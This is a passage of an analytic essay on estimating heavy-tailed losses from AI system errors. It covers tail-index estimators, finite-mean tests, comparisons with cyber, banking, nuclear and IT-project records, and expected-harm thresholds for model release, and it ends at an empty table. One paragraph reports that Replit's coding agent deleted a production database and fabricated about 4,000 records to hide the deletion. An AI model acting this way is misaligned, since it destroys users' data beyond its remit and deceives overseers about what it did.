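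The estimate also depends on how the evaluator treats the largest losses. In *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity*, Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2023) applied several estimators to a commercial database of cyber losses, including versions that trim the largest values because some huge reported losses may never be realized. The estimates varied greatly, and the resulting insurance premiums ranged from affordable to prohibitive. Trimming is reasonable when a recorded amount is doubtful, but the evaluator should report the estimate with and without trimming.

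### Why the mean-excess plot fails

Actuaries often check a generalized Pareto fit with a mean-excess plot, which shows the average excess over each loss level v. When ξ is below 1, the average excess is

β/(1 − ξ) + vξ/(1 − ξ),

a straight line in v. An upward slope s therefore implies that ξ = s/(1 + s).

That fraction is below 1 for every positive s, so an evaluator who estimates ξ from the slope will always conclude that the mean is finite, however steep the line. For the ten losses, the average excess is $504,000 over a threshold of $100,000 and $1.15 million over a threshold of $1 million. The line through these two points has a slope of 0.72, which gives ξ = 0.42 and a tail index of 2.4. If the largest loss had been $32 million, the slope would have been 13.5 and the tail index 1.07, which still implies a finite mean.

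More data does not help when the mean is infinite, because the average excess that the plot is meant to estimate does not exist. Ghosh and Resnick (2009), in *A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots*, proved that the plot then converges to a random curve, whose height depends on how large the biggest losses happened to be. Two large samples from the same system can therefore give quite different plots. Even when the mean is finite, the plot is extremely sensitive to the largest observations, as *Are your data really Pareto distributed?* (2013) warns.

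Klar (2023), in *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions*, proposed a replacement that divides the difference between each pair of losses above a level by their sum, then averages these ratios. Each ratio lies between 0 and 1, so the average always exists. For a Pareto distribution, the average is the same at every level. It is about 0.57 when α is 0.5, 0.39 when α is 1 and 0.23 when α is 2.

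Klar applied the plot to 40 losses from wind disasters. Earlier tests had not rejected a Pareto distribution for these data, and estimates of the index ranged from 0.605 to 0.791. But on the new plot, the average fell from 0.45 for all 40 losses to 0.33 for the largest 15 and 0.16 for the largest 10. Under a Pareto distribution, those values would correspond to tail indices of 0.79, 1.26 and 2.89, so the tail seems to get lighter as the losses get larger.

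### Testing the fit against rivals

Any estimator will fit a power law to any data, so the evaluator also needs to check whether a power law is plausible. Clauset and colleagues measure the largest gap between the observed and fitted curves. They then simulate many data sets from the fitted power law, fit a new power law to each, and measure its gap. The p-value is the share of simulated data sets with a larger gap than the real data.

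The power law is the hypothesis under test here, so readers who know p-values from clinical trials may misread the p-value. A small one counts against the power law, and Clauset and colleagues reject it at 0.1 or below. A large one means only that the data do not rule the power law out. In their simulations, lognormal and exponential samples of 100 values or fewer usually passed as power laws.

The next check is a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how likely the observed losses are under the power law and under a rival, such as the lognormal. A small p-value from this test means that chance is unlikely to explain why one distribution fits better, while a large one means that the data are not enough to distinguish the two.

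When that happens, the evaluator should use both distributions in making the decision, because they can still give very different probabilities for losses larger than any in the record.

### How little small samples settle

The standard error of the Hill estimate gives an approximate 95% interval of

α̂ ± 1.96 α̂/√k.

An estimate of 0.9 from 30 tail losses has an interval of 0.58 to 1.22. (If the losses follow an exact power law with a known cut-off, a more accurate formula gives 0.61 to 1.25.) At the lower end, the index is well below 1, so the mean is infinite. At the upper end, the mean is finite and about five and a half times the smallest loss in the tail.

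The number of losses needed to exclude a tail index of 1 depends on how far the estimate is from 1. The last column assumes that the tail consists of the largest 5% of incidents.

| Estimated tail index | Tail losses needed to exclude 1 | Total incidents needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 21 | about 400 |
| 0.8 | 62 | about 1,200 |
| 0.9 | 312 | about 6,200 |
| 0.95 | 1,387 | about 28,000 |
| 1.1 | 465 | about 9,300 |
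| 1.2 | 139 | about 2,800 |
| 1.5 | 35 | about 700 |

These numbers are for the Hill estimator. At an estimate of 0.9, the rank-size regression would need about 620 tail losses, and the generalized Pareto fit would need nearly 1,400.

The interval accounts only for chance variation, and it is valid only if the losses are independent, the cut-off is right and the record is complete. The 100 incidents in the previous section gave an index of 0.80, for which this formula gives an interval of about 0.64 to 0.96. Reporting delay alone moved that estimate to 1.06, outside the interval. An evaluator can include uncertainty about the cut-off by resampling the full list of losses and choosing a new cut-off each time, as Clauset and colleagues suggest. Gaps in the record need the separate corrections described in the previous section.

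Few decisions should depend on whether the index is 0.95 or 1.05. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* points out that when α is slightly above 1, the mean exists but nobody will ever observe it. With a Pareto distribution and α = 1.05, the mean is 21 times the smallest loss. Even after a million errors, about half of that mean typically comes from losses larger than any seen so far. An evaluator then faces almost the same problem as one whose costs have no finite mean.

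### Tests for a finite mean

Some statistical tests ask directly whether a moment, such as the mean, is finite. They differ in what they assume at the start:

- **Infinite unless the data show otherwise.** Trapani's test of 2016, which *Measuring productivity dispersion* (2019) describes, adds artificial randomness to the sample moment to obtain a statistic with a known distribution when the true moment is infinite. Because of the added randomness, two analysts with the same data can get different p-values.
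- **Finite unless the data show otherwise.** *Testing Finite Moment Conditions for the Consistency and the Root-N Asymptotic Normality* (2020) builds a test of this kind from the largest observations.

According to *Subordinated Gaussian Random Fields* (2020), a bootstrap test by Fedotenkov quickly loses accuracy for higher moments, and a later one by Ng and Yau does better for many distributions.

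With little data, a test will usually fail to reject its null hypothesis. In *Measuring productivity dispersion*, Trapani's test failed to reject an infinite variance for almost all combinations of country and year. This does not establish that the variance is infinite. An evaluator with 30 losses from AI errors could probably find no evidence against an infinite mean with one test and no evidence against a finite mean with another.

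If a test wrongly declares an infinite mean to be finite at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution, it can recognize a finite mean from a sample of 10,000 errors at most about 6% of the time. The reason is the same as in the Bahadur–Savage theorem. If one in a million of any system's errors had a cost drawn from system A's distribution, that system's mean would become infinite, but only about 1% of samples of 10,000 errors would contain such a cost.

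A sample of 10,000 errors also can't reliably show that A's mean cost is infinite. Capping A's costs at $32 billion would make the mean finite but change only about 1% of samples of that size. A test that wrongly rejects a finite mean at most 5% of the time would therefore detect A's infinite mean at most about 6% of the time.

Useful tests avoid this limit by assuming that the pattern among the largest observed losses continues beyond them. If it does, a test can give good evidence about whether the mean is finite, although the interval for the tail index gives much the same evidence and is easier to interpret. If a cap on losses or a new kind of failure changes the pattern beyond the observed losses, neither the test nor the interval will detect the change.

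### A worked case: cyber events with many victims

*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) follows most of these steps with data like those an AI insurer might one day have. The researchers used Google's Gemini to find claims that shared a cause among cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. This produced more than 150 events with at least two victims each, covering more than 5,000 claims. In a manual check of 300 of the linked claims, four had the wrong label.

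The power law was fitted to the number of victims in each event rather than to dollars, because insurance payments leave out losses below the deductible and above the limit, and open claims contained placeholder amounts. Claims from years with fewer claims in the data were given more weight. The four events known to have cost about $1 billion or more were all in the top ten by this measure.

The fitted exponent was 1.74, with a goodness-of-fit p-value of 0.524, so the test did not reject a power law. Since 1.74 is a density exponent, the tail index is 0.74, which is below 1, so the fitted distribution has no finite mean. If at least 32 of the events were above the tail cut-off, the usual 95% interval for the tail index would exclude 1.

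Henderson and colleagues correctly give the slope of the exceedance curve as −(α − 1), where α is the density exponent, but then use the wrong exponent in 10^(−1.74) ≈ 0.183, their formula for the chance of an event ten times as large. The result is correct, but the exponent should be −0.74, since 10^(−0.74) is about 0.18 and 10^(−1.74) is about 0.018. Events become about 5.5 times rarer with each tenfold increase in size, but a reader who used the printed exponent would think they become 55 times rarer.

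The tail index of 0.74 is for the number of victims, so the mean cyber loss in dollars may still be finite. If ten times as many victims means ten times the cost, the index in dollars is also 0.74. If ten times as many victims means less than about 5.5 times the cost, the index in dollars is above 1 and the mean is finite. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the loss per record falls as data breaches get larger. In their data, the most expensive event, the CrowdStrike outage, ranked only third by number of victims.

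The two rival distributions, a lognormal and a power law that eventually falls off exponentially, also remain possible, and both have a finite mean. On average, each fitted slightly better than the pure power law, though not significantly. The second can never fit worse, because it includes the pure power law as a special case, but this isn't true of the lognormal. Henderson and colleagues kept the pure power law partly because they wanted a worst case. That is a sensible reason to use it, but it isn't evidence that the pure power law is true.

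They then refitted the power law to 10,000 resampled data sets and calculated how often events of each size would occur, compared with the largest event in their data, the MOVEit breach.

| Size compared with MOVEit | Average return period | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 times | 4.2 years | 2.9 years |
| 10 times | 27.8 years | 40.2 years |
| 100 times | 205.9 years | 621.0 years |
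| 1,000 times | 906.1 years | 4,486.4 years |

In one forecast, a MOVEit-sized event costs $2 billion and a $200 billion event is expected about every 206 years. This forecast still makes sense when the mean cost is infinite, because it concerns the chance of exceeding one size. But the standard deviation of the estimated interval is three times its average, so the data barely constrain it.

Averaging return periods also makes large events look rarer than the fits imply. Suppose half the fits gave a return period of 50 years and half gave 362. The average return period would be 206 years, but the average yearly chance would be about 1.1%, or once in 88 years. An evaluator should average the yearly chances, or report the median and range of the return periods.

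Past losses provide a rough check on the model. Henderson and colleagues value MOVEit at $1 billion and count nine events at least ten times as large in the 28 years since 1998, whereas the model predicts about one. They point out that 82% of the losses in that longer record came from 1998 to 2004, so the risk may have changed. Still, the comparison gives no reason to treat 206 years as a cautious estimate.

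### Two checks on a published exponent

In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) studied thefts and other exploits in decentralized finance, which runs financial services through smart contracts. For 601 exploits with total losses of $9.6 billion, they report a power-law exponent of about 1.33, a largest gap of 0.150 between the observed and fitted curves, and a p-value below 0.001. They conclude that the losses follow a power law.

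Elem and Talmon do not specify whether 1.33 is the tail index or the density exponent, so the first step is to check which they mean. The mean is finite if 1.33 is the tail index, but infinite if it is the density exponent, because the tail index is then 0.33.

If the tail index were 0.33, the largest of 601 losses would typically make up about two thirds of the total, compared with about 5% if it were 1.33. The largest technical exploit they describe, the Ronin Bridge theft, cost $625 million, or 6.5% of the total. This suggests that the tail index is 1.33 rather than 0.33, although the calculation assumes that all 601 losses follow one power law.

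The second thing to check is what the p-value tests. If it comes from the usual goodness-of-fit test, a value below 0.001 is strong evidence against the power law, though Elem and Talmon take it as confirmation. The size of the gap supports this reading, because with 601 observations from a known distribution, a gap above about 0.08 would occur less than once in 1,000 samples, and theirs is nearly twice that.

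Rejecting this fit would not show that the mean is finite, because the largest exploits might still follow a power law above a higher cut-off, with an index greater or less than 1. To find out, an analyst would have to refit the individual losses, starting by choosing the cut-off.

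## What loss records in comparable fields show

Nobody appears to have published a tail index for the costs of AI incidents. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Cristian Trout of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and colleagues, several of them from insurers, warn only that losses from AI agents "could become heavy-tailed" if little effort goes into controlling the largest ones. An evaluator who needs a number has to take one from a field with a longer record, usually banking, nuclear power, IT projects or cyber incidents. Most estimates of the tail index for monetary losses in these fields lie between about 0.5 and 1.2.

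### Banks, nuclear power and IT projects

Banks call a loss "operational" when it comes from a mistake, a fraud or a system failure rather than a bad loan or a fall in the market. Moscadelli's 2004 paper, *The modelling of operational risk*, analysed losses collected by the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards. Risk.net's *Bank of Italy official posts op risk paper* puts the sample at more than 47,000 losses from 89 banks. According to Chen and colleagues, the estimated tail indices for eight business lines ranged from 0.7 to 1.2. Six were below 1, which implies an infinite mean, but only two significantly so. Even with this much data, the other six lines could have had a finite mean.

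Pooling losses from 89 banks might exaggerate the tail, because the same mistake can cost a large bank far more than a small one. Giacometti (2007), in *Heavy-tailed distributional model for operational losses*, avoided this problem by using data from a single large European bank and still estimated a tail index below 1.

For nuclear accidents, Chen and Wang cite tail index estimates of 0.6 to 0.7. These are so far below 1 that even a short record can be informative. At an estimate of 0.65, the usual confidence interval for the Hill estimator excludes 1 with only 14 losses in the tail. Nuclear insurers had more success in estimating frequency. Trout and colleagues report that the insurers, with very little data, estimated about one serious accident per 400 reactor-years, and a later study found that this was the right order of magnitude. A government report from the same period had estimated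 one per 20,000.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2022), cited by Chen and Wang, studied cost overruns in 5,392 IT projects and found a tail index of 1 or less among the largest. They suggest that overruns grow so large because the parts of an IT system depend on each other, so a problem in one part spreads to others. But they measured overruns relative to the budget, so their index may not hold for overruns in dollars.

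Chen and Wang collected these examples to show that infinite-mean models occur in practice, so their list doesn't show how common such models are. They also mention that financial returns usually have a finite mean, and that the Swiss insurance regulator's default tail indices for most major damage insurance lie between 1 and 2. An evaluator who used the Swiss defaults would therefore nearly always assume a finite mean.

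### Cyber losses

Cyber incidents are the most popular comparison for AI, and Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, give the most detailed estimates. They used three databases:

- **Advisen**, a commercial database compiled from public sources, has 111,253 incidents after they merged entries about the same one. Only 5,789 of these, about 5%, have a known financial loss.
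- **SAS OpRisk Global** covers publicly reported operational losses above $100,000. They used text mining to pick out 2,123 cyber events.
- **Privacy Rights Clearinghouse** has 6,733 data breaches with the number of records exposed, but no dollar amounts.

Eling and colleagues separated malicious events, such as hacking, from negligent ones, such as system errors and accidental disclosures. Most mistakes by AI agents would count as negligent. Eling and colleagues used two automatic methods to choose the tail cut-offs, so each group of losses appears twice in the table. The estimates come from the rank-size regression, which they preferred to the Hill estimator.

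| Financial losses | Losses in the tail | Tail index | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advisen, malicious | 87 | 0.90 | 0.63 to 1.17 |
| Advisen, malicious | 156 | 0.85 | 0.66 to 1.04 |
| Advisen, negligent | 34 | 0.64 | 0.33 to 0.94 |
| Advisen, negligent | 61 | 0.54 | 0.35 to 0.73 |
| SAS, malicious | 67 | 0.97 | 0.64 to 1.29 |
| SAS, malicious | 136 | 0.84 | 0.64 to 1.04 |
| SAS, negligent | 43 | 1.15 | 0.66 to 1.64 |
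| SAS, negligent | 27 | 1.18 | 0.55 to 1.80 |

Eling and colleagues conclude that cyber losses have an infinite mean in most cases. Six of the eight estimates are below 1, but six of the eight intervals include 1. The other two intervals, both for negligent events in Advisen, are entirely below 1, while the SAS estimates for negligent events are above 1. The estimates from the two databases therefore differ most for the category closest to AI errors, although the gap is small enough to be chance. Part of the gap may also arise because Advisen has more accidental disclosures and SAS leaves out small losses.

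The evidence for an infinite mean is stronger for the number of records or accounts affected. The tail index estimates run from 0.38 to 0.82, and seven of the eight intervals are entirely below 1. But these indices are for records, not dollars, so the mean cost could still be finite. Some of the fits also use a doubtful cut-off for the tail. In the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse data, one method placed 1,218 of the 1,553 negligent breaches in the tail.

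The missing dollar amounts are a bigger problem. If large costs are more likely to become public, the tail looks heavier than it is, and a true index of 1.2 could appear as the 0.9 that Eling and colleagues found for malicious events in Advisen. They checked for selection bias by comparing incidents in the six months before and after US states passed laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches, and found no clear change in the size of losses. This is only mildly reassuring, because the laws don't require companies to disclose what a breach cost.

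The choice of estimator also affects the result. Eling and colleagues also analysed ordinary operational losses from SAS. For the 1,179 largest negligent losses, the Hill estimator gave 0.85 (interval 0.80 to 0.90) and the rank-size regression gave 0.98 (0.90 to 1.05). An analyst who used only the Hill estimator would report strong evidence of an infinite mean, but the regression's interval includes 1.

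Malicious events became exponentially more frequent over the two decades in the data, while their severity did not change significantly. It is less clear whether the tail is changing. Eling and colleagues write in their introduction that the tail index is falling for malicious events and steady or rising for negligent ones, but their detailed results for financial losses show a slight rise for malicious events and a slight fall for negligent ones. Neither trend is a safe basis for a forecast. The estimates come from two-year windows, and an average window in Advisen contains only about 36 negligent losses with a known amount, before any cut-off. Recent windows are also incomplete, because incidents entered the database an average of 836 days after somebody first noticed them.

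### The case for a finite mean

Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) found that the number of records exposed in data breaches listed by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse followed a lognormal distribution, which has a finite mean. Eling and colleagues estimated tail indices of about 0.4 to 0.5 from the same database. The two results are partly compatible, because Edwards and colleagues described breaches of all sizes, while a tail index describes only the largest, and a wide enough lognormal can also produce tail-index estimates below 1. Both results are about the number of records, so neither shows whether the mean cost in dollars is finite.

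Dacorogna and colleagues studied financial losses from cyber complaints to the French gendarmerie and found a finite mean. Complaints to a police force probably include many small frauds that never reach the news, and few of the worldwide incidents that dominate commercial databases. The finding may therefore hold for an ordinary victim but not for a software company whose products are used worldwide.

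Eling and colleagues also cite Woods and colleagues (2021), who inferred cyber losses from insurers' prices and found that a gamma distribution performed best. A gamma distribution always has a finite mean, but the prices reflect losses only up to the policy limits. Peters and colleagues applied several estimators to the Advisen database and found that, even within one database, whether the mean appears finite can depend on the method.

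In the American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, Eling describes modelling six extreme cyber events and finding losses "generally within the realm of insurability", though with significant uncertainty. This finding is compatible with an infinite mean, because the modellers chose how severe each scenario would be and the results don't cover larger events. Insurers also rarely pay the whole loss. Eling, Ibragimov and Ning note that most cyber policies cover less than $1 million and that more than 90% of cyber losses are uninsured. Insurers may therefore be able to bear their share even if their customers' losses have no finite mean. The insurers' own position is also unsettled. In *From ransoms to ruin*, Ramjee and Leverett (2025) describe the statistical features of cyber risk, including concerns about insurers' solvency, as "still emerging".

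### How AI losses could acquire a heavy tail

AI agents could produce a heavy tail in at least three ways: through shared models, faults that spread before anyone stops them, and sudden jumps in behaviour.

According to Trout and colleagues, three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, so one fault can reach many customers. Suppose a faulty update costs each customer of an AI application $500, and the chance that an application has more than n customers is 1/n. The chance that the update costs more than x dollars in total is then about 500/x. This is a tail index of 1, so the mean total would be infinite if the number of customers had no limit, even though no customer loses more than $500. The assumption about customer numbers is plausible, since Chen and Wang report that firm sizes follow a power law with an index of about 1.

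Trout and colleagues cite a vulnerability that could leak customer data from every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. They add that security researchers, not attackers, have found most such vulnerabilities so far, and that most application developers keep a second provider's model ready as a backup. A backup helps less when a model keeps working but gives wrong answers than when it stops working, because nobody knows to switch.

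The second way depends on a race between the damage and the people trying to detect it. Suppose the damage from a fault doubles at regular intervals, for example because agents copy a bad instruction to one another, and that monitoring is equally likely to catch the fault at any moment. The final loss then follows a power law with

tail index = 1.44 × (doubling time)/(average time to detection).

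If the damage doubles every hour and detection takes an hour on average, the index is 1.44 and the mean is finite. If detection takes two hours on average, the index is 0.72 and the mean is infinite. Agents often fail silently, which can slow detection. Trout and colleagues describe how Replit's coding agent, after deleting the production database, invented about 4,000 records to cover up the deletion. In practice the doubling stops once the fault has spread to every system it can reach, which limits the loss.

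*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models the third way. A control parameter, which could represent computing power or the strength of an attack, varies at random. The AI system stays in a safe state and causes no loss while the parameter is below a critical value. If the parameter exceeds that value, the system jumps to a different state and causes a loss that depends on how far the parameter exceeds it.

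If the loss grows as the parameter's distance past the critical value to the power q, the tail of the losses depends on the tail of the parameter. A parameter with a tail index of κ gives losses with an index of κ/q, one with an exponential tail gives losses with a finite mean, and a bounded one gives bounded losses. The losses therefore have a power-law tail only if the parameter is assumed to have one. If the loss is instead largest just past the critical value and shrinks as the distance to the power −q, the losses have a tail index of 1/q as long as the parameter can land arbitrarily close to that value, and their mean is infinite when q is 1 or more.

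Perrier's proof mixes the two cases. It assumes that losses become unlimited just past the critical value, but then uses a formula in which they grow with distance from that value. He calls his model a toy model, presents no data, and doesn't say what the parameter would be in a real system. The model gives a reason to look for sudden jumps in an AI system's behaviour, but not to prefer one tail index over another.

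Trout and colleagues also see signs in the public record that the tail is getting heavier. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025, a solar company was suing Google over false AI search results that it said had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. But the largest loss on record tends to grow as incidents accumulate, even if the distribution of losses stays the same. If the number of incidents doubles every year, the typical largest loss of the year rises by about 40% a year at a tail index of 2 and more than doubles at 0.8. A few striking cases are not enough to distinguish this effect from a real change in the tail.

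### What review, reversibility and permissions change

Companies can check an AI agent's action before it happens or undo it afterwards, which nuclear operators cannot do with a meltdown. These safeguards reduce losses but do not necessarily change the tail index. If a human reviewer catches 90% of errors of every size, a tenth remain at every size and the index stays the same.

The index rises only if the reviewer is better at catching expensive errors than cheap ones. If each tenfold increase in cost halves the chance that an error gets past review, the index rises by about 0.3, enough to take it from 0.8 to 1.1 and make the mean finite. Such a pattern is plausible for payments, because the amount is visible and companies already check large ones more carefully. It is less plausible for software, where a one-line change can look harmless and bring down a system.

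Reversibility works in a similar way. A good backup can reduce the loss of a deleted database to a few hours of work, but it can't recall leaked data. If an agent takes both reversible and irreversible actions, the irreversible ones will cause most of the largest losses, however rare they are. Limiting the agent's permissions can do more than review or reversibility because it can cap the loss itself.

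Trout and colleagues cite an encouraging analysis by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, in which AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025. An index of incidents roughly doubled each year, while an index of usage grew by about 350% a year. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are noisy. Even if the fall is real, it concerns only the frequency of incidents, so it is compatible with any tail index for the size of losses.

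### Borrowing a distribution

In *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025), Perrier proposes a formal method in which an evaluator starts with a "lookalike" distribution from a comparable process, such as the operation of conventional warehouse robots, and adapts it to AI. The evaluator can add a small chance of an extreme failure, with a cost drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution, or start with the lookalike unchanged and re-estimate it as AI data arrive.

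Perrier demonstrates the approach on an imaginary delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods and delivering them. The table gives the simulated cost or delay, in arbitrary units. Expected shortfall is the average of the worst 5% of cases.

| | No AI | AI picks goods | AI at all three stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 12.97 | 10.86 | 11.83 |
| 95% quantile | 42.84 | 37.78 | 30.58 |
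| Expected shortfall | 50.45 | 44.82 | 63.09 |

Using AI at every stage gives the lowest 95% quantile but the highest expected shortfall, so an evaluator who looked only at the quantile would miss the extra danger. But these results depend on parameters that Perrier made up. When he simulated the same business with a different model of how failures at one stage affect the next, full use of AI raised the 95% quantile from 91 to 167 instead of lowering it.

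The borrowed tail can determine the result by itself. In the simulation above, the AI picking system has about a 2% chance of a failure whose cost follows a Pareto distribution. If that distribution's tail index were 1 or less, the true mean and expected shortfall would be infinite however small the chance of failure, even though the simulation would still produce finite figures.

Re-estimating with AI data is sensible, but it corrects estimates of ordinary losses long before it corrects estimates of the tail, because the early data may contain no extreme failures. Perrier's example of re-estimation also uses a Weibull distribution, which has a finite mean whatever its parameters, so new data could reveal an infinite mean only if the evaluator noticed that the distribution fitted badly.

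### Matching AI uses to records

The best record to borrow from is one whose losses arise in the same way as the AI system's would, and a shared label is not enough to show that they do. In UNSW BusinessThink's *Why cyber risk classifications may be mispricing insurance cover*, the researcher Malavasi says that categories of cyber incident help companies plan a response but are much less useful for forecasting losses. In the table below, the figure for cyber events with many victims is Henderson and colleagues' estimate from cyber insurance claims, described in the previous section.

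| AI use | Closest record | Tail index in that record | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent that changes live software or databases | Negligent cyber events | 0.54 to 1.18 | Agents act faster, but backups can undo some of the damage |
| Agent that makes payments or trades | Bank operational losses | 0.7 to 1.2 | The agent may have a much lower spending limit than a bank's staff |
| AI that runs a large software project | IT project overruns | 1 or less | Managers can cancel a project before the overrun grows |
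| Model or platform that many companies share | Cyber events with many victims | 0.74 | The index counts victims, not dollars |
| AI that controls a power grid or chemical plant | Nuclear accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 | The physical hazard and the safety systems are different |
| AI that drafts text for staff to check | None of these | – | Most errors cost only the time to correct them |

For most of these uses, the borrowed range of tail indexes includes 1 or comes close to it, and the choice of index within that range greatly changes the expected share of very large losses. Among losses above $100,000, about one in 63 would exceed $100 million with an index of 0.6, one in 1,000 with an index of 1, and one in 4,000 with an index of 1.2.

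*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends calculating quantiles and expected shortfall only from a defensible loss distribution. Where none exists, it recommends reporting stress scenarios, such as the failure of a component that many systems share, rather than inventing a tail figure. A tail index borrowed from banks or data breaches would rarely provide a defensible distribution, but it can help an evaluator decide how large a loss the stress scenarios should include.

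## Expected-loss thresholds and the choice of an upper limit

The tail index matters most when someone decides whether to release a system by comparing a risk estimate with a threshold. If the threshold is an average yearly loss, and losses have no finite mean, any system with even a tiny chance of causing such losses exceeds it. Analysts usually avoid this result by assuming, often implicitly, that losses cannot exceed some maximum, and the choice of maximum can then determine whether the system passes.

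### From capabilities to expected harm

In 2024, AI companies that had thresholds for releasing a model defined them by what the model could do, without stating how much harm they would accept. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed defining thresholds by the likelihood and severity of harm instead. Such a threshold can be a single figure, such as an expected loss, or several pairs of likelihood and severity. In their opening example, the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. This threshold limits an exceedance probability, so it makes sense even if the mean loss is infinite.

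Koessler and colleagues argued that risk thresholds would help companies spend safety resources consistently, make them act on their risk estimates, and stop them from deciding how much risk is acceptable after seeing the result. But they warned that AI risks are extremely hard to estimate and that a threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They therefore recommended that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them, and that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds until the estimates improve.

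Companies have been slow to put numbers on the risk they accept. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and none reached 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Many of the policies used words such as "severe" without tying them to a measurable condition. The most detailed expected-harm calculations come from researchers outside the companies.

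### SaferAI's six steps

The research organization SaferAI published a method for estimating these risks in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.
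3. Estimate these quantities for attackers without AI.
4. Choose benchmarks that indicate how much an AI model could help.
5. Ask experts how the quantities would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to nine cyber scenarios.

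The experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and their confidence in the range. Murray and colleagues then fit a distribution to each answer. For probabilities, they use a beta distribution, which lies between 0 and 1. For quantities such as damage, they use a PERT distribution, which runs from a minimum a to a maximum b, peaks at m, and has the mean

(a + 4m + b)/6.

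Because the maximum, b, is finite, the mean is finite too. Suppose the fitted distribution for the damage from one attack runs from $100,000 to $50 million and peaks at $1 million. Its mean is about $9.0 million, of which the maximum contributes $8.3 million. Raising the maximum to $500 million would raise the mean to about $84 million. The expected damage is therefore almost proportional to the maximum, which is usually the input with the least evidence.

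The method also assumes a finite mean before anyone fits a distribution, because it asks experts to estimate the average damage. Their ranges describe uncertainty about that average and don't capture how much damage varies between attacks. If damage has no finite mean, the experts are estimating a number that doesn't exist. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates total risk when losses are fat-tailed, and they advise modelling tail risks separately. The gamma and lognormal distributions they mention as alternatives for costs would not remove the assumption, because both always have a finite mean.

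### Attack volume, success and harm

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use expected harm to compare companies' thresholds for cyberattacks. The versions they compared were hard to reconcile because Google DeepMind's referred to additional expected harm, OpenAI's referred to what a model can do, and Anthropic's current policy had no cyber threshold. Anterola and colleagues argue that translating such thresholds into expected dollars per year would make them comparable and let outsiders audit the assumptions. A common unit also makes it possible to weigh trade-offs, such as the one between tighter safeguards and wider access.

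Their formula is

expected yearly harm = ∑ N × P × h, summed over kinds of attack,

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance of success and h is the harm per success. The table gives four of their ten kinds of attack, before any help from AI.

| Kind of attack | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Yearly harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credential phishing | 80 million | 10% | $10,000 | $80 billion |
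| Enterprise ransomware | 50,000 | 50% | $4 million | $100 billion |
| Supply-chain compromise | 700 | 10% | $500 million | $35 billion |
| Strategic national-scale compromise | 12 | 10% | $10 billion | $12 billion |

Anterola and colleagues chose the values so that the ten rows add up to $500 billion, an outside estimate of yearly cybercrime damage with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They then estimated how much harm a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add by increasing the number of attacks and their chance of success. They estimated $67.9 billion a year if anyone could use the model through a public interface, and $0.32 billion if only vetted customers could. Public access therefore fails their reference level of $1 billion a year, while vetted access could pass if audits confirmed that the vetting works. They call all the inputs illustrative.

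The special difficulty here is h, the harm per success, rather than the number of attempts or the chance of success. Anterola and colleagues use a fixed dollar amount for h and fit no distribution. Multiplying by a fixed amount gives the expected harm only if that amount is the mean harm per success. If the mean is infinite, no fixed amount is correct. Their sensitivity checks vary the total baseline and the strength of defences, but not the spread of harm within a kind of attack.

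The $500 billion total may have the same weakness. It is based partly on surveys of victims, scaled up to the whole world, and a survey will usually miss the few victims with the largest losses.

An infinite mean would also make their safeguard targets useless. They divide the $1 billion reference by the $67.9 billion from public access to conclude that safeguards must cut exposure to about 1.5% of its public level. If the expected harm were infinite, the permitted exposure would be zero, so a restriction on access would be enough only if it removed the risk completely.

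### Does a finite world solve the problem?

Losses cannot exceed the total that exists to be lost, so the true mean harm must be finite. Taleb and Cirillo list upper limits for many kinds of loss, including the world's population for war deaths and the size of the planet for environmental harm. However, a finite mean can still depend almost entirely on the value of the upper limit.

Suppose losses follow a Pareto distribution with a smallest loss θ and tail index α, and every loss above a cap H counts as H. The mean is the area under the exceedance curve up to H:

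mean = θ + ∫ (θ/x)^α dx = θ/(1 − α) · [(H/θ)^(1 − α) − α],

with the integral taken from θ to H. (When α is exactly 1, the mean is θ[1 + ln(H/θ)].)

For example, if the smallest loss is $1 million and the cap is $1 billion, H/θ is 1,000. Henderson and colleagues estimated a tail index of 0.74 for the number of victims in cyber events. With that index, the exponent is 0.26, and 1,000^0.26 is about 6.03. Subtracting 0.74 and dividing by 0.26 gives 20.3, so the mean is about $20 million. The table repeats the calculation for other caps and tail indices.

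| Cap | α = 0.6 | α = 0.74 | α = 0.9 | α = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
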